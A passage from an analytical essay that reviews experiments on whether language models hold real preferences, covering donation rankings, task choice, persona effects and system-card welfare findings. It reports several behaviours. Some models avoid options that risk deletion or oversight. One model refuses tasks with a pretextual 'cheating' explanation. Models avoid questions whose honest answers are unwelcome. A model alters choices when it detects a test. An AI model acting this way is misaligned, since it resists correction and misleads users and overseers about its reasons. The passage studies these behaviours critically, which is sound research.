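This also makes it less clear that the appeal for effort *motivated* the models. It may have indicated that the user wanted a longer and more elaborate answer. The same is true of the instruction to "really go for it" that Everitt's group gave to Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the appeal shows that the answers could be improved and that the judges could detect the improvement, but not that any reward could have produced it.

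The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these rankings don't act as incentives for better writing in the models tested, which did not include the most capable ones of the time. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. The first conclusion is already useful for safety. If a model ranks people of one nationality above people of another, we can't infer that it will work harder for the people it ranks higher. It might still favour them if asked to decide who should receive aid, because it would then have to choose between the groups.

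Preferences may also fail to carry over from a questionnaire to a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the weights that models seem to give various considerations in one-off questions with the weights that best explain their moves in strategic games. The models seemed more concerned about their partner's payoff when answering the questions than when playing the games. Every model also appeared to care a great deal about the environment in the questions, but much less in the games.

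### Advice, refusals and quiz questions

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that some of a model's behaviour follows its ranking of options. They asked five unnamed leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and to rank 36 of the recipients directly. For every model, the ranking implied by its choices and its direct ranking had a correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

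In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among the recipients, the models recommended larger shares for the ones they ranked higher.

The models' preferences carry over to donation advice, but the two tasks are very similar. A model may treat both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" as asking which recipient does more good. Similarly, a restaurant critic's recommendations will match the critic's ranking, even if the critic would rather eat at home. The prompt for the donation advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own opinions. And the model gives up nothing by giving the advice, since the money is the user's. The advice still matters to the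 user, who may not know that the model has a ranking.

The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. This is some evidence that the rankings affect whether a model answers as well as what it says. But training could produce both results, since a model that learned to be cautious about controversial organisations would rank them low and avoid discussing them.

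The results were much weaker when the models had to perform a task for a recipient. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and said that correct answers would earn donations for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even the largest improvement was less than one percentage point, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

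One of the models that did better for its favourites also refused more of these questions when the donation would go to a recipient it ranked low. In those cases it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating, although the competition was the same whoever received the money. Someone who read only its explanations would not have seen that its refusals were related to its ranking.

On longer tasks, which required the models to search the web or solve security puzzles, performance did not differ significantly between the five recipients each model ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. The researchers warn that these tests were too small to detect a slight effect. They suggest that training for helpfulness may be suppressing the models' preferences, or that the rankings may consist of associations learned from text that were always too weak to affect performance. If training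 is suppressing the preferences, they could reappear in a model with less training for helpfulness, whereas weak associations might never matter much.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues linked choice more closely to behaviour by making their 20 models begin the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When the amount of writing was the same, the models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. The difference was larger in more capable models, although this trend could be due to chance among the nine models that didn't reason before answering.

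In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and each model labelled the questions' features itself. The results are given on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking rated 310 points lower, with the other labelled features held constant. A model that would otherwise choose evenly between two questions would therefore pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

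The models nearly always preferred questions that the researchers called "leisure". To create these, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then worked backwards to questions that would lead to similar writing. So what models write freely predicts which questions they choose. It didn't predict what they did in every open-ended setting, though. Of the 400 pieces that the models wrote without instructions, 84% were contemplative, often about memory or attention. But when the models had free time with a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

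In a third experiment, the models chose between pieces of professional work. They favoured scientific and technical jobs and avoided real estate. The researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens, about 200 words, but the models had no way of knowing this would happen.

More capable models also made fewer circular choices. Part of this trend comes from position bias. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured whichever professional task came first by odds of about 257 to 1. If a model always takes the first option and the order is random, its choices will be circular as often as if they were made by coin toss, whatever preferences it might have among the tasks.

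When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions, though the rank correlation was no longer significant. For professional work, the remaining correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging how reliable a model's choices are. However, the results without the biased models are more relevant to whether more capable models have more coherent preferences *about tasks*, and those results are less clear.

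### Whether doing the task makes the choice costly

Economists often distrust answers to hypothetical questions, so they give people the option they choose. Someone who says she would rather sort 160 words than 80 may change her mind if she has to sort them. Wang and colleagues argue that their experiments do the same, because the model has to do the task it chooses.

For a person, sorting more words means more boredom and less time for other things. We don't know of any similar loss for a language model. Its conversation ends when it finishes the task, so the extra work doesn't take time from anything else. The work is a drawback for the model only if it already prefers to avoid it, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Having the model perform the task therefore gives its choice a consequence, but not necessarily one that is bad for the model.

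Giving the choice a consequence is still an improvement on asking a purely hypothetical question, because the model then has to do the task it chose. Researchers could measure how much difference this makes by asking the same questions with and without that requirement. They could also attach a drawback to the choice, as experimenters did with the hermit crabs. For example, they could test how many Roman numerals a model will write to be able to write a metaphor afterwards, and whether it will write more of them for the tasks it usually chooses.

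### What training and imitation can explain

Wang and colleagues think that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the goals of training don't easily explain them. Developers want models to do tedious work, so they have no reason to train models to avoid it. But training can have unintended effects. The tedious tasks in the experiment all had right answers, so a longer list of words to sort gave a model more chances to make a mistake. This wasn't true of the creative tasks, such as listing metaphors. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes would therefore choose shorter lists for the tedious tasks, even if tedium made no difference to it. Researchers could test this with a tedious task that has no wrong answers, such as writing down arbitrary numbers.

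The model could also be imitating people. People often complain about dull work, and a model that learned from their writing might choose as they would. The contemplative essays are harder to explain this way, because people mostly write about other things. Those essays could reflect an idea of how a thoughtful AI would write, and the model may choose "leisure" questions because it produces answers to them most readily.

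Training better explains why the models avoid unwelcome truths. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give lower ratings to answers they don't want to hear. Wang and colleagues also suspect this, and call the result covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the person who asked it. But the models had to choose one of two questions to answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would avoid an unwelcome question that came alone, as most questions to a chatbot do.

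A preference that comes from training or imitation can still be real. People get many of their tastes from their parents and friends. But the origin of a preference affects what we should expect elsewhere. If a model avoids long lists because it might make mistakes, it should stop avoiding them when it has a program to check its work. If it avoids them because they are tedious, the program should make no difference unless it also makes the work less tedious. The researchers had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from.

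### Points against deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used threats to try to give models a reason not to choose the highest-scoring option. Eight models played a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. The researchers told them to maximise their points, but in five versions also warned them of a penalty for choosing 3. Depending on the version, the penalty was less computing power, the loss of some abilities, human oversight, a shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time instead. The researchers varied the strength of each consequence from 0 to 10 and ran every version 50 times at each level.

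The strength of the consequence had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. Only five combinations showed coherent preferences by the researchers' stricter standard, which also required a large and orderly change in behaviour. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the chance reached 50%.

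The standard tests whether a model's choices change with the severity of the threat more than whether they are coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 always took the three points when the threat was a shutdown, however long, and the researchers counted this as no trade-off. But a player who cared only about points, or one who was following the instructions, would do the same without being incoherent. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed gradually, and only when the threat was losing some of its abilities. The prompt described that loss on a scale from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", so it isn't clear which threat the model was responding to.

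The researchers also never varied the number of points, so the experiment can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weighing deletion against points or following a rule such as "avoid anything that is at least as likely as not". If it was weighing them, it should accept a greater risk of deletion for 30 points than for 3, whereas under the rule the number of points should make no difference.

It did test whether the models were avoiding deletion only to earn more points later. When the prompt announced the final round, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much as before, and GPT-4o became more sensitive to human oversight. These results count against the idea that the models were only protecting their future scores. GPT-5's response to losing abilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as partial support for that idea. But the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16,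 and the final-round test used a fifth as many runs, so the smaller sample alone may explain the change.

The researchers had no power to delete a commercial model, and they acknowledge that they couldn't carry out their threats. A model that recognised this had nothing to lose by choosing 3, and one that avoided 3 may have been playing a role in the game. It could have learned that role from the many stories about computers that fear being switched off. The researchers also suggest that safety training could explain some of the selective responses.

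### Which character is choosing

A language model can answer as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a clerk. If its choices change with the persona, a preference ranking measured under one persona may not hold under another. Wang and colleagues cite *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), among other papers, for the finding that a model's behaviour largely follows the persona it is imitating. Slama and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Lee and colleagues, who found that models' values stayed stable under many personas.

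Changing the persona helps show whether a preference belongs to the model or to the character it is playing, just as changing the instruction or the model helped trace the preference of the system that booked travel to Leeds. If a model avoids tedious tasks as an assistant but seeks them out as a meticulous clerk, it seems better to attribute the preference to the character. A tendency that remained in every role would be a better candidate for the model's own preference, unless it was a fault such as position bias.

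Most users meet only the character that the developer has trained the model to play by default. Anthropic tests that character's preferences and reports the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 invented ones. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Claude Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more strongly than any other model tested. It was also the first to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

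Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so the first two results are what we would expect from successful training. Training on long, difficult tasks might also explain the liking for difficulty and autonomy. *Section 5*, another summary of the card, reports that Anthropic also found a correlation between the preferences the model expressed and its internal representations of emotion. This is closer to what mentalists look for than choices alone. But a model might also represent enjoyment when it writes about a character who enjoys difficult work, and a correlation doesn't show that the representation affects the choice.

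Anthropic's newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, includes an assessment of the models' welfare. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the assessment contains few surprises. *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier model, objects that such assessments rely on answers to test questions, and that newer models may just be better at giving the right answers.

The newest card gives some reason to take this objection seriously. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a judge model that reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity concluded that Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little information about how this changed the model's behaviour.

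In response to this kind of worry, Wang and colleagues argue that the choices they give models have no obvious right answer. A model that knows it is being tested still has to guess whether the tester wants it to write metaphors or crossword clues. This reply works well for choices between harmless tasks, but less well for questions about deletion or oversight, where a model could easily guess which answer would reassure its developer.
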